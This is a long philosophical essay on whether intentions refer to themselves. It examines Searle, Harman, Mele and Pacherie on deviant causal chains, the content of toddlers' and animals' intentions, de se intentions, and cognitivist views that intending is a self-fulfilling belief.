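Searle argues that an intention, unlike a desire, is satisfied only if it causes the intended action. He concludes that this requirement is part of the intention's content, but on Mele's account it could belong to the attitude of intending. Searle and Mele therefore disagree about whether an intention's content must include every condition for its success.

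According to Pacherie, Searle holds that a state's conditions of satisfaction depend partly on its content and partly on features outside its content. He puts the causal requirement inside the content, but direction of fit suggests that it could be outside. Peter's intention and his sister's prediction have different directions of fit, and nobody explains this by supposing that Peter had an extra thought about what should match what. The difference in fit is part of the difference between intending and predicting. If the kind of state can determine whether the mind has to match the world or the world has to match the mind, it might also determine that the state has to bring about the match.

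*Intentions and Personal Identity* held that to intend something is to intend oneself to do it. *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* (2013) rejects the related claim that people can intend only their own actions. It argues that intentions necessarily involve the agency of the person who has them, but only in a formal and generic way that doesn't make that person's actions separate targets of the intention. The causal requirement may also be formal and generic in this way, since it is the same for Peter's intention to clean his stove as for Carol's to read a paper in St. Louis. If it never varies, mentioning it doesn't help to say what either of them intends.

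Searle and Harman can answer that the route from intention to result does vary, and that what varies belongs in the content. They are right about the steps of a plan, but a plan can include steps without mentioning the intention behind them. In Harman's second version of Mabel's case, the accident happens before she has carried out her planned step of fetching Ted. That missing step is enough to show that she did not do what she had planned.

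Harman could simplify the plan so that no step is missing. Suppose Mabel intends to run Ted over in her driveway and has nothing more definite in mind. Then the accident matches her plan, and something else has to explain why she did not kill him intentionally.

Searle also appeals to a parallel between intention and perception. But Mikhail Kissine, in the journal *Logique et Analyse*, regards perception as a mental activity, not a state that represents something. Anyone who agrees with Kissine cannot use perception as a model for the content of intentions.

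### Betty's shot explained in two ways

In the second version of Betty's case, her intention to shoot a man makes her so nervous that her finger contracts on the trigger. Her plan for this moment has only one element, pulling the trigger, so a missing step cannot explain why she did not fire intentionally. The two accounts explain it as follows:

| | The content specifies the route | A separate condition covers the route |
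|---|---|---|
| What Betty intends | That this very intention will lead her, in the normal way, to pull the trigger | To pull the trigger |
| Why the shot was not intentional | Her finger did not contract in the way she intended | Her finger's movement fitted her plan, but her intention did not guide it |
| What still needs explaining | What makes a way normal | What guidance is |

Mele says that the plan in an intention guides the agent, who monitors his progress towards the goal. Pacherie describes Searle's intentions in action similarly, as shaping a movement until it is finished. One can test for guidance by asking what would have happened if circumstances had changed. If the man had stepped behind a wall, someone deliberately squeezing the trigger could have stopped, but Betty's finger would have contracted anyway.

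A defender of self-reference must also appeal to guidance. Like most people, Betty doesn't know how intentions normally produce movements. If she intends hers to work "in the normal way", she must mean whatever way that is, which philosophers or scientists would have to find out. Suppose they find that an intention works normally when it guides the movement. On the self-referential account, Betty's shot was then not intentional because her intention did not guide it, and guidance was part of what she intended. But the lack of guidance already explains why the shot was not intentional, without the further claim that she intended guidance.

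However, guidance is difficult to define. In one example, a patient's nerves no longer carry signals to his arm, so a neurophysiologist reads the patient's intentions from his brain and stimulates the nerves to move the arm as the patient intends. Philosophers often treat this as a deviant causal chain because it depends on another person's decisions. In a second example, the patient only needs an assistant to hold together the wires that connect his nerves. This chain also depends on what another person does intentionally, but the patient seems to be moving his own arm. If the neurophysiologist follows the patient's intentions faithfully, those intentions guide the arm equally well in both cases, so guidance does not explain why only the first seems deviant. Self-reference doesn't help, since the patient's intention doesn't work in the normal way in either case.

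Difficulties like this have led some philosophers to agree with Davidson that nobody will specify the right kind of causal history. Others build on Harry Frankfurt's idea that people guide their movements when they act, and argue against Mele that such control does not require mental states as causes. If they are right, Searle's formulas are mistaken about more than content, because an intention could succeed without causing an action.

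The self-referential account gives a clear answer to what deviant chains deviate from: the route the agent intended. On the other account, they deviate from the way intentions work when they control action, which seemingly should be the same for everyone. But whether a chain is deviant can depend on the agent's own plan. Suppose Betty can never bring herself to squeeze a trigger, but knows that resolving to shoot makes her so nervous that her finger contracts. She takes aim, resolves to shoot, and relies on her nerves to do the rest. The causal chain is the same as before, yet this time she seems to have killed the man intentionally.

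Harman can easily explain the difference, because Betty's intention now leads to the shot by the route she had in mind. A condition that required the intention to guide every movement would give the wrong verdict, but Mele's account does not need so strict a condition. A plan can include anything, so it can include Betty resolving to shoot and her finger contracting as a result. Her intention guides her as she aims and resolves to shoot, and she leaves the last movement to her nerves, as a bowler leaves the ball to roll once he has released it. The condition should therefore require the intention to guide only what the plan leaves to the agent. Betty's new intention may well refer to itself, but Mele can accept that some intentions do.

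### The experience of acting

Searle has another argument for self-reference that does not depend on cases where things go wrong. Pacherie explains it as a response to an objection to earlier causal theories of action, which distinguished actions from other movements only by their causes. These theories seemed to imply that a woman raising her arm knows she is acting only because she knows what caused her arm to rise. But people are usually aware of acting as they act, without thinking about causes.

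Searle responds that an intention in action continues throughout the movement and can be conscious, in which case the agent has an experience of acting. On his view, this is more than an experience of one's arm going up because part of the intention's content is that the intention itself causes the movement, so the agent experiences the movement as something her intention is bringing about.

This would give self-reference a purpose in every conscious action, including the vast majority that involve nothing deviant. It cannot support a claim about all intentions, though, because Searle allows that an intention in action may be unconscious. Someone who gets up and paces the room while thinking about a philosophical problem may have no experience of acting. Searle's description is open to doubt even for conscious actions. As Peter scrubs the oven, he is aware of scrubbing it and of adjusting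 his grip when the sponge slips. His intention's continuing control over his arm might explain that awareness even if he does not represent that control.

### Staying at home and not voting

Intentions not to do something are harder for the self-referential account to explain. Mele's example is an intention not to vote in tomorrow's election. He suggests that a person with this intention is settled on not violating a simple plan, the plan not to vote. The plan does not refer to the intention, and the person can avoid violating the plan without taking any steps.

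Judy, for example, decides at six o'clock to stay at home instead of going to a party. By seven she is absorbed in a novel and has forgotten both the party and her decision. Nothing tempts her to go out, the novel would have kept her at home anyway, and she is still there at midnight. On Mele's account, she did what she intended because she never violated her plan. On Harman's account, she intended this very intention to ensure that she did not decide to do something else. It did not ensure this, because she no longer had the intention after seven. Searle's formula requires the intention to cause her to stay at home, and it did not do that either. Yet it would be odd to say that her evening had not gone as she intended.

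Harman could compare Judy with Peter, who forgot his plan and cleaned the stove absent-mindedly. Peter did what he had intended without carrying out his intention, and perhaps Judy did too. The comparison is not very convincing, because cleaning a stove takes a series of movements that Peter's intention could have directed but didn't, while staying on a sofa involves much less for an intention to direct.

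A variation on the case creates a problem for Mele's suggestion. This time Judy is so tempted by the party that she would go unless she resolved not to. She makes the resolution, but faints from the strain and lies there until morning. She has not violated her plan, and her intention caused her to stay at home, but she did not stay at home intentionally. Harman can explain this by saying that her intention was positive and did not work in the way she intended. Mele would have to add a condition. He could say that not violating the plan is enough for her intention to succeed, but that she stays at home intentionally only if she has some control over whether she gives in to the temptation.

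The account with simpler content therefore needs different conditions for acting and for refraining. It is still no more complicated than Harman's, which gives positive, conditional and negative intentions different contents. It also handles Judy's evening with the novel better, and it explains Betty's shot without attributing to her any view about how intentions work. Its main weakness is that it relies on a notion of guidance that nobody has fully explained, but Harman and Searle need to explain the right route as well. None of these cases prevents Searle from holding that ordinary agents represent the causal role of their intentions in some way that requires no concept of an intention or a cause.

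## Can an intention refer to itself without the agent representing itself?

This question matters most for agents with few concepts, because the critics objected that self-reference makes the content of intentions too sophisticated. A toddler reaching for a biscuit or a dog digging for a bone is much more likely to be thinking about the biscuit or the bone than about intentions and causes.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a state can be about itself without using a concept of itself. But the replies that require less of the toddler also bring the self-referentiality thesis closer to the satisfaction claim, that an intention succeeds only if it causes the action. Armstrong, Burge and McDowell already accepted that claim.

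### What a toddler would have to know

Harman considers the objection as it applies to a child who has no concept of intention, and asks what having the concept requires. It can't require a theoretically adequate concept, since adults don't have one either. If the test is whether the child can use the word "intend" or something like it, then children do intend things before they have the concept, but Harman sees nothing in this to prevent those intentions from referring to themselves. If the test is whether the child does anything that requires the concept, then a child who intends to get a biscuit already has it, provided that intentions refer to themselves and that only someone with the concept can have an intention that does so.

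This is a fair defence, but its last step assumes the thesis. Harman may assume it to show that the thesis is compatible with what we know about children, but that gives no reason to believe the thesis, and it makes the concept of intention so undemanding that the dog has it too. A better test would not assume the thesis. Suppose a child throws a ball at a red skittle and misses, but the ball bounces off the wall and knocks it over. A child who represents his intention as having to work in a certain way should find something lacking in this success. If he is simply delighted, he may have had only a fallen skittle in mind.

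Searle's 1991 reply to his critics would make even this test inconclusive. Searle distinguishes what an intention represents from how the agent represents it. The agent represents his intention's causal role under a "mode of presentation", the particular way a thing appears to someone who perceives or thinks of it, and he need not know how this works. So the delighted child might still have represented that role without being able to notice that it had gone wrong.

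Searle's distinction is sound. A dog can recognise its owner's walk, though it would take a specialist in gait to say what the dog recognises. But we can find out which features of the walk the dog responds to by changing them one at a time. Without such evidence, a theorist could use the distinction to credit a child with almost any content, by claiming that the child has it in some form that nobody has described. This is why Pacherie wants a description of the form.

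Pacherie also finds that the objection has more force against planning than against acting. On Searle's theory, a child who means to build a tower after lunch represents a whole action, which includes an intention in action. She concludes that the child needs some conscious grasp of what an intention in action is, as well as concepts of actions such as building. An animal might therefore be able to act on purpose but not to form a prior intention.

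### The magnet and the glass of water

Pacherie looks for the missing description in Marc Jeannerod's work on the neurophysiology of movement. Jeannerod held that the brain controls a movement through a motor representation. Pacherie identifies this with Searle's intention in action, because both start a movement and then guide it to the end. A motor representation represents the body as something that exerts force, and it also represents the goal of the movement. It represents an object in terms of what the agent can do with it. The same shape might be "an elongated rectangle" to someone looking at it and "graspable with thumb and forefinger" to someone about to pick it up.

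Brain injuries can separate these two ways of representing an object. Pacherie cites a patient, described by Goodale and colleagues, who could not recognise objects but shaped her hand accurately to their size and form when told to pick them up. This is some evidence for non-conceptual content, which a person's mental state can have even if the person lacks, or isn't using, the concepts needed to express it. Pacherie thinks intentions in action must have such content, because otherwise small children and animals, who presumably lack the concepts, could not act.

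The content also becomes more definite during the movement. Someone who reaches for a glass begins with estimates of how far to reach and how hard to grip, and corrects them using what she sees and feels on the way. She gets this information only because she has started to reach.

To find out whether any of this amounts to self-reference, Pacherie constructs cases in which an agent intends a movement and the movement occurs, but the intention remains unsatisfied. In one case, adapted from Searle, electrodes on a man's scalp detect when he forms the intention in action to raise his arm. They switch on a magnet in the ceiling, which attracts his metal watch and pulls his arm up. His arm goes up as a result of this intention in action, which is all that Searle's formula requires. Yet both Searle and Pacherie are reluctant to say that the man has carried out his intention. Pacherie suggests that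 he intended his arm to go up through the particular internal process that his motor representation represents, and that the magnet bypassed this process.

At this point self-reference seems redundant. Perhaps bodies are built so that only an intention in action can cause the process it represents. If so, whenever the process occurs, an intention of the right kind has caused it, and the intention's content need not include this.

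Pacherie tests this suggestion with an example. At 10:00, a thirsty speaker forms the intention in action to drink from the glass of water in front of her. Just as she is about to reach for it, a loud noise startles her and she forgets her intention. At 10:05, she forms a new intention to drink, and drinks. Neither she nor the glass has moved, so both intentions represent the same process. If an intention required only that this process occur, the drink at 10:05 would also satisfy the 10:00 intention. Pacherie finds this wrong because the speaker acted only on the 10:05 intention, and acting on another intention of the same type is not enough to satisfy the first.

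Someone who thinks that a person can fulfil the intention to skip breakfast by forgetting about breakfast may not be persuaded. But the conclusion is better supported here, because an intention in action is supposed to guide a movement, and the movement that the 10:00 intention was supposed to guide never began.

It now seems the content must mention "this intention" after all. Pacherie tries to avoid this by appealing to what the speaker sees. The 10:00 intention includes her perception of the glass at 10:00, and perceptions are token-reflexive, because each is accurate only if it stands in the right causal relation to the scene at the time. The presence of the glass at 10:05 does not make the 10:00 perception accurate. So the whole intention could get its link to one particular occasion from the perceptions it contains.

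Pacherie raises an objection to this herself. There was a glass in front of the speaker at 10:00, so the speaker's perception was accurate. One could then say that the 10:00 intention was satisfied partly by the glass at 10:00 and partly by the drinking five minutes later. Pacherie answers that the intention represents the perception as one element of a process. The 10:00 perception must therefore be accurate and also belong to the process that results in the speaker's reaching for the glass, and it did not belong to that process.

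Pacherie's analysis thus divides causal self-reference into two parts. The causal part comes from representing the action as a bodily process that only such a representation can cause. The self-referential part comes from the token-reflexive perceptions, which tie the intention to its occasion. Pacherie answers "yes and no" to whether this vindicates Searle's claim that the self-reference is internal to the content. It does in so far as self-reference follows from what the content includes, but not if Searle meant that self-reference is a separate component that nothing simpler explains.

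Her answer favours Mele more than it may appear to. On her analysis, a full statement of an intention's content would mention a process and certain perceptions, but would not have to mention the intention itself. Anyone who knew how the process and perceptions worked could infer the rest.

The analysis may not cover every case. Suppose the speaker forms the intention to drink, loses it for a second when a question distracts her, and then forms it again, all without taking her eyes off the glass. A single perception of the glass lasts throughout and guides her hand when she reaches. By Pacherie's conditions, her drinking seems to satisfy the lost intention as well as the new one. Pacherie could reply that each intention contains its own perception. But then the perceptions differ only because they belong to different intentions, so they can't be what makes the intentions' conditions differ.

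To explain the case of the child who plans a tower, Pacherie relies on the experience of imagining oneself doing something. Jeannerod held that a motor representation is normally unconscious but becomes conscious when something blocks or delays the movement. Imagining a movement and preparing to make it activate the same area of the brain, and both raise the heart rate. Pacherie suggests that a person whose movement is delayed becomes aware of the intention separately from its effect, and so gets some grasp of herself as an agent before she has any concept of agency. This explains how a child could begin to represent her own intentions in action, but it does not show that she does so whenever she plans something.

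### Three ways for a state to concern itself

The satisfaction claim could be true of Peter's intention to clean his stove in at least three ways:

- By description: Peter intends that the intention he forms at nine o'clock will lead him to clean his stove. The words "the intention he forms at nine o'clock" happen to fit this intention.
- By a token-reflexive element: Peter intends that this intention will lead him to clean his stove. The element expressed by "this intention" refers to whatever intention contains it.
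- By an unrepresented condition: Peter intends to clean his stove. Intentions succeed only by causing what they represent, but nothing in Peter's intention stands for this requirement.

Descriptions require the most of the agent, since Peter needs the concept of an intention to describe one. They are also unreliable, because a person can describe something without realizing what it is. *Guarantee and Reflexivity* illustrates this with Oedipus, who once thought that the solver of the Sphinx's riddle killed Laius. He was thinking about himself without knowing it, and he thought "I killed Laius" only later. Likewise, Peter might intend that the last intention he forms this morning will get his stove clean. If that intention turns out to be the last one, it refers to itself by accident.

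It would help if Peter also thought "and this is the last one", but then he would be using the token-reflexive element the description was meant to replace. *Agency and the First Person* makes a similar point about people who think of themselves. A separate condition about what the person knows or intends is either insufficient to explain how they do this or assumes what it should explain.

A token-reflexive element refers by a rule, as the word "I" refers to whoever uses it. *Guarantee and Reflexivity* discusses an account on which a self-conscious thought needs only a concept governed by such a reflexive rule. Children use "I" correctly long before they can state the rule. Similarly, something in a toddler's intention might refer to that intention without her having any idea that it does. This is the best version of Searle's reply, but it works only if intentions contain such an element,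 and Pacherie's perceptions are the only detailed candidate so far.

An unrepresented condition requires nothing of the agent. John Perry's "Thought without Representation" (1986) is about thoughts whose truth depends on something they don't represent. Perry imagines people in a place called Z-land who never think about the weather anywhere else. When they think that it is raining, their thought is true only if it is raining in Z-land. Nothing in the thought stands for Z-land, and nothing needs to, because their thoughts about the weather always concern the same place.

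Once people receive weather reports from other places, they have to represent which place a report is about. Something similar may hold for intentions. The dog never has to consider which of its intentions will get it to the bone, so it doesn't have to represent this. Judy wonders whether she will stay at home unless she firmly resolves to, so she has to think about what her resolution would do, though that thought need not be part of what she intends.

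Kelly (2005), in *Closing the Gap*, defends the unrepresented condition for perception using Searle's own principle that a state can have a certain content only if that content is, in principle, accessible to consciousness. Kelly questions whether someone who sees a truck can be conscious that the truck is causing her to see it, because he doubts that a visual experience which included this would be any different from one which didn't. Searle replied that a woman can imagine a yellow Volkswagen as vividly as if she saw it, and that the only difference between imagining the car and seeing it is that she experiences herself as causing the imagined scene. Kelly answers that this shows at most that seeing does not feel like something she causes, not that it feels like something the car causes.

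Kelly agrees that a person sees a truck only if the truck causes the experience. He takes this to be a condition on seeing, as opposed to hallucinating, and not part of what the experience represents. Fukui (1999), in *Perception, Intentionality and Self-Reference*, reaches a similar conclusion and argues that Searle makes his claim because he fails to distinguish what a state represents from the state's conditions of satisfaction.

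Searle can more easily defend his claim about action, because people do seem to experience themselves as making their arms move. But if we apply Kelly's argument here, the experience appears to be that *I* am raising my arm, not that this intention is raising it. Most people would struggle to say what experiencing the intention as raising it would be like.

### Does the content contain itself?

A critic may object that self-reference is incoherent, whatever concepts it requires. Let p be what Peter intends, and let A be his cleaning the stove. If the intention refers to itself, then apparently:

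p = A happens because of p

To find out what Peter intends, we replace the p on the right with what it stands for, and then do so again:

p = A happens because of (A happens because of p)

p = A happens because of (A happens because of (A happens because of p))

Each replacement leaves another p to explain. If grasping the content requires spelling it out in full, nobody could grasp it. Harman has only one intention where others had an endless series, but that doesn't help, because that one intention now seems to have endless content.

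The mistake is to use p both for Peter's state of mind and for its content. What causes Peter to clean the stove is a state that he entered at nine o'clock. Call this state s. The thesis should then read:

The content of s = A happens because of s

Here s stands for the state itself, and we don't have to replace it with a statement of its content. The sentence "This sentence has five words" works the same way. If we tried to replace "this sentence" with the whole sentence, we would never finish, but we can find the sentence on the page and count its words. To check whether Peter has carried out his intention, we need to know whether he cleaned the stove and whether the state he entered at nine caused him to do it, and we can answer both questions without going back to the state's content.

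Although the content of state s mentions s, we don't need to know that content to tell which state s is. We can identify it by whose it is and when he entered it, as we find a sentence by its position on a page. Even if someone could complete the endless expansion, the result would describe a type of intention that both the 10:00 and the 10:05 intention to drink would fit. We can distinguish them only by pointing to the particular state.

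Some self-reference remains defective. "This sentence is true" gives us nothing to check, because we would already have to know whether it is true to find out. An intention whose only content is its own success would be equally empty. Peter's intention does not have this problem because it is also about a stove.

All three ways an intention can concern itself therefore avoid the circle. A description can pick out s without stating its content, a token-reflexive element can refer to s directly, and an unrepresented condition leaves s out of the content.

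Harman returned to the subject in *Self-reflexive thoughts* (2006). In his response, *Harman on self referential thoughts* (2006), Christopher Hill reports that Harman maintained that such thoughts are possible and useful, and he agrees on both points. Hill's example is the thought that every thought, including this present one, has a logical structure. He is sure that this thought exists because he has had it several times, and he asks how we could tell the whole truth about thoughts without it.

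The example is good evidence that self-reference is coherent. Its usefulness is more debatable, since the simpler thought that every thought has a logical structure already applies to itself. Anyone who has Hill's thought also has the concept of a thought and is deliberately thinking about thoughts. People sometimes do this, but that gives us no reason to expect an intention to clean a stove to refer to itself.

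### The intention and the person who has it

Harman's formula, that because of this very intention one will do A, mentions the agent as well as the intention. These are separate references, and in principle a content could include either without the other:

| | The agent is not in the content | The agent is in the content |
|---|---|---|
| The intention is not in the content | The stove gets clean | I clean the stove |
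| The intention is in the content | This intention leads to the stove getting clean | This intention leads me to clean the stove |

So even if every intention refers to itself, it might not refer to the person who has it. The lower left content excludes many outcomes that Peter would not count as success. For example, it is not satisfied if his sister cleans the stove on a whim, because his intention did not lead to that. But if his intention leads him to pay her to clean it, the lower left content is satisfied and "I clean the stove" is not.

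*Impersonal Intentions* (Morgan 2018) discusses whether anyone could have an intention that leaves the agent out. Morgan is replying to Matthew Babb, who argued in 2016 that all intentions are *de se*, meaning that they are about the agent in the way that thoughts expressed with "I" are. According to Babb, when we say that Jill intends Jack to go running, we must mean that she intends to see to it that he does. Otherwise Jill would be making Jack's decisions, which only Jack can do.

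Morgan accepts that nobody can make another person's decisions, but points out that many intentions don't involve other people's decisions. Suppose Jill intends that Ayers Rock cease to exist. She has to do something to bring this about, such as pressing a button that launches a missile. On one model Morgan describes, processes below the level of thought select the button, just as people who move an arm twitch muscles they never intended to twitch. Jill then destroys the rock intentionally, although her only intention was about the rock. Morgan doubts that people often act like this, because someone who is pressing a button can usually say that she is. Acting like this may even be impossible for any agent, but Babb's point about making decisions does not show that it is.

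Morgan takes another model from Ruth Millikan, on which intentions are about the agent but still not *de se*. Millikan holds that each person has a mental name for herself that leads directly to action. Jill expresses hers in speech as "I", but it refers to her much as "Jill" does, not because she is the one using it. No one else could use it to refer to himself, as anyone can with the word "I".

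Babb also argued from conflicts between intentions. On Monday Jill decides to phone her mother at four o'clock on Thursday. On Wednesday, forgetting this, she agrees to meet her boss at the same time. When she notices the conflict, she gives up one of the intentions, and Babb thinks that only an agent who thinks of herself in the first person could do so. Morgan replies that even if Jill has to think "I intend this, and I also intend that", only this thought must be *de se*, not the intentions it is about. He compares her to a person who notices that she believes both that climate change is real and that it is not. That person's thought is about herself, although her beliefs are about the climate. Likewise, Jill can think about her two intentions without either of them representing itself.

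Morgan admits that there are no clear counterexamples to Babb's claim, since one can always redescribe Jill's intention as an intention that she see to it that the rock ceases to exist. But he doubts that the claim would explain much even if it were true. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was making a mess, until he realised that the torn bag was in his own cart. Before that, he might have intended that the messy shopper stop. If all intentions are *de se*, this one was too, yet it did not lead him to look in his own cart. Being *de se* therefore can't explain why his behaviour changed when he finally thought "I am making a mess".

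The same pattern appears in cases where the agent doesn't fail to recognise himself. Someone who intends to leave for a meeting at three, but doesn't know that it is now three, stays in his office. People often intend to do things later, so nobody would explain this by saying that every intention is about the present moment. Morgan expects a single explanation to cover all these cases, and it would have to be about something more general than intentions.

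Anderson and Perlis's example of a robot leaking oil, in *The roots of self-awareness*, suggests a possible explanation. The robot, JP-B4, has a rule that leaking robots must go to the repair shop, and a procedure for finding, grabbing and towing them there. If it acquires the belief "I am leaking oil", it searches for a robot called "I" and reports that it can't find one. Anderson and Perlis then change the procedure so that the name "JP-B4" makes the robot drive itself to the shop. Now the belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" has the effect on the robot that "I am making a mess" had on Perry, although it contains no word like "I". They conclude, following Millikan, that what matters is how a symbol is connected to the parts of the agent that produce action. If they are right, an agent can act on its own behalf with only a name for itself, provided that the name is connected to its movements in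 the right way.

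## Is an intention a belief that makes itself true?

Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it. Harman held the weaker version, that intending includes believing. The stronger version, that intending is believing, gives a new reason to think intentions refer to themselves. Peter thinks he will clean his stove only because he has settled on it. If settling on it is the same as coming to believe that he will do it, then a full account of what he expects to happen this afternoon has to mention the effect of that belief.

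### A belief about its own effects

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman defined intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations" that a person has because he wants them to come true, and that "represent themselves as such". For example, if Peter intends to clean the stove, he expects to clean it, and this expectation leads him to do so. He has the expectation because he wants it fulfilled, and its content includes both its effect and his reason for having it. Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV* give a shorter version, in which the agent believes that he will perform the action as a result of having that very belief.

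Expectations do not usually move people to act, so Velleman has to explain why the ones he counts as intentions do. He says that people have a general desire to know what they are doing. Once Peter expects to clean the stove, he can satisfy this desire by cleaning it, whereas lying down on the sofa would leave him puzzled about himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman objected that such a desire should move people to fulfil any expectation about themselves, including the expectation of tripping over a step or mispronouncing a word. Velleman can deny that these expectations are intentions, since nobody has them out of a desire to trip or mispronounce a word. But that doesn't explain why they seem not to move people at all, even a speaker who doesn't care how she pronounces the word.

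Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, raises a different problem about the same desire. If asked, someone putting butter in her basket would probably deny that she was doing it in order to know what she was doing, but on Velleman's theory she would be wrong. Langton finds it strange that such a rationalistic theory implies that people are mistaken about themselves whenever they intend anything.

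Kieran Setiya's *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007) presents a version of this view without the general desire for self-knowledge. For Setiya, an intention is a belief that can guide and motivate action. Its content is roughly "I will do A, partly because of this very belief." This version avoids both objections but does not explain why some beliefs about one's future can motivate action when most cannot.

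### The man who cannot sleep

Harman discusses Derek Parfit's example of an insomniac whose belief that he will stay awake keeps him awake. The man does not intend to stay awake, and is probably desperate to sleep. In the version in *Velleman on Intention* (Holton 2009), he also realises that his belief is keeping him awake, and so comes to believe that he will stay awake partly because of this very belief. His belief makes itself true and refers to itself, so these two features are not enough to make a belief an intention.

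Harman answers that intentions depend on desire in a way that predictions do not. The insomniac predicts a bad night because he has had several, and he would predict it whatever he wanted. Velleman also requires a desire, for the same reason. Holton agrees that it would be much more plausible to say the man intended to stay awake if a desire to stay awake had motivated his belief.

It is hard to say what it means for a belief to "rest on" a desire. Suppose the insomniac is enjoying a novel and wants to stay awake for another hour to read it. He still bases his prediction on previous nights, so he still doesn't intend to stay awake. Now suppose he longs to see a meteor shower at three in the morning, and the longing makes him believe, against the evidence, that he will be awake for it. His excitement then keeps him awake. Here a desire produced the belief, but the belief looks like wishful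 thinking that happened to come true.

Harman can exclude this case by saying that the desire must support the belief in the way that desires support the conclusions of practical reasoning. But he defines practical reasoning as reasoning about what to intend, so defining an intention as a conclusion of practical reasoning would be circular, as he himself notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people can intend things spontaneously, for no particular reason.

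In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe practical reasoning without mentioning intentions. On their account, a person reasons practically when she concludes that she will do something because she sees it as a suitable means to an end or a suitable end in itself. We can tell whether her belief is an intention by asking why she is going to do it. The belief is an intention if she answers with the point of doing it, and a prediction if she answers with evidence that it will happen. She need not have deliberated, and "for no reason" can be an answer when we ask what the point is.

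This deals with the ordinary insomniac, who would tell us about last night. The man waiting for the meteors is a harder case, because he might well tell us the point of staying awake. Marušić and Schwenkler restrict practical reasoning to matters that are up to the agent, so they can say that staying awake is not up to him. But it is hard to explain what makes something up to a person without saying that it depends on what he decides or intends, which suggests that the account is still circular, though less directly.

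In later work, Harman looked at what an intention does instead of where it comes from. An intention guides action through practical thought. Someone who intends to stay awake makes coffee, or at least considers it, while the insomniac lies still with his eyes shut. This is a better test, since it also excludes someone kept awake by excitement alone. But it raises a problem for cognitivists, because Bratman also gives plans the role of guiding the search for means, and he doesn't think that plans have to be beliefs.

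### Two predictions that would both be right

A belief that affects its own truth also raises a problem about evidence. Nora is standing on a high diving board. Let p be her confidence that she will jump, and let f(p) be her actual chance of jumping when she has that confidence. Confidence steadies her and doubt makes her hesitate, as follows:

- f(p) = 0.9 if p is at least 0.5
- f(p) = 0.1 if p is below 0.5

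A fixed point is a prediction that remains correct once the agent has made it and responded to it. In Nora's case, it is a level of confidence p that equals her resulting chance of jumping, f(p). The only two fixed points are 0.9 and 0.1. If she starts at 0.6, she can work out that her chance of jumping is 0.9 and raise her confidence to match. If she starts at 0.4, she can use the same reasoning to lower it to 0.1.

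Suppose that Nora has kept a record of a hundred earlier attempts. She jumped on 45 of the fifty where she was confident and on five of the fifty where she was doubtful. She can learn f from the record, but not which fixed point to choose. Her overall rate of jumping, 50 in 100, doesn't help her choose either, because if she adopted 0.5 as her confidence, her chance of jumping would immediately become 0.9.

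Now swap the two values. Tom has a letter to post. When he is confident that he will post it, he stops thinking about it and usually forgets. When he doubts it, he leaves the letter on top of his shoes and usually remembers:

- f(p) = 0.1 if p is at least 0.5
- f(p) = 0.9 if p is below 0.5

Tom has no fixed point, because any confidence of 0.5 or more is too high and any lower confidence is too low. This depends on the sudden drop in his chance of posting the letter when his confidence reaches 0.5. If his chance instead fell steadily from 0.9 when he had no confidence to 0.1 when he was certain, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a confidence of 0.5 would be correct. More generally, any f without jumps has at least one fixed point. But at a confidence of 0.5 Tom would still lack the belief that cognitivists require, because someone who is only half confident of posting a letter does not believe that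 he will post it.

### Believing ahead of the evidence

Paul Grice objected to the idea that we form beliefs about our own actions without sufficient prior evidence. He said it would make decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). Nora's evidence supports both predictions equally, so if she believes she will jump only because she wants to, she seems to be doing what we criticise in people who expect to win the lottery because they want to.

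Grice thought that a person first settles his will, which involves no belief about success, and then infers what he will do from the state of his will and what he knows of his abilities. This works well for Peter, whose decision to clean the stove is new evidence that he will clean it. It works less well for Nora, because her chance of success depends on her confidence. If she decides to jump but still doubts that she will succeed, her chance is only 0.1, and she has no basis for inferring success.

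Velleman and Harman hold that a person may form a belief without prior evidence if she will have sufficient evidence for it once she has formed it. If Nora becomes confident, her confidence and her record together will support the belief that she will jump. If she instead comes to believe that she won't, she will have sufficient evidence for that belief too. Velleman accepts this. He thinks that an agent can sometimes correctly affirm either of two incompatible statements about her future, and that this sheds light on freedom. The evidence permits either belief, and her desires can determine which one she forms. For Tom, by contrast, Velleman's condition rules out any confident belief, since whichever one he formed would give him evidence against it.

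Langton doubts that people can form beliefs in this way. In an example from Holton's notes on her criticism, a box contains a square of card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. You know that you would be right if you believed it was red, but you would be equally right about blue, and you don't seem able to form either belief. A prize for a red card would give you a reason to want the belief that it is red, but wouldn't make that belief much easier to form. Langton also asks whether you would be entitled to the belief if you could form it, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and here the world would fit the belief instead.

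Marušić and Schwenkler reply to this second worry by distinguishing two ways of accepting something as true. A person can accept it to reflect the truth, which requires evidence, or to create the truth, which requires seeing that truth as worth creating. They do not allow people to believe something because the belief would be useful, so Nora may believe that she will jump because jumping is worthwhile, but not because believing it would calm her. It is less clear how they should treat the card. If a red card is worth having and its colour depends on what you believe, the case resembles one in which the matter is up to you, yet forming the belief still seems odd.

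Langton compares intention with the faith of William James's climber, who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber has never made such a leap and has no evidence that he can, but confidence will help him make it, and doubt may kill him. In later work, Setiya thinks that our intentions may be exempt from the demand for prior evidence when we know how to do what we intend. This exemption could apply to Nora, who has made the dive fifty times, but it would not apply to the climber, even though he needs the belief.

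### Predicting a decision before making it

Marušić and Schwenkler also claim that if an action is up to someone, evidence about whether she will do it must be inconclusive from her point of view. They regard settling the question by evidence as a kind of bad faith. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues against this way of separating prediction from decision. In one of her examples, your best friend is certain that you will decide to adopt a child, and because you trust your friend, you are certain too. You have not yet made this momentous decision, because you do not yet see the reasons for it as your friend predicts you will. Your certainty need not interfere as you come to see them. If anything, you become more confident that your friend knows you well.

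Hieronymi argues that a person can decide about a future she regards as certain, and that an opponent who denies this confuses certainty with being beyond one's influence. A person whose genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever she does, faces an uncertain future that her decisions can't affect. In the case of the person adopting a child, what she will do is certain, but only because she will decide to do it.

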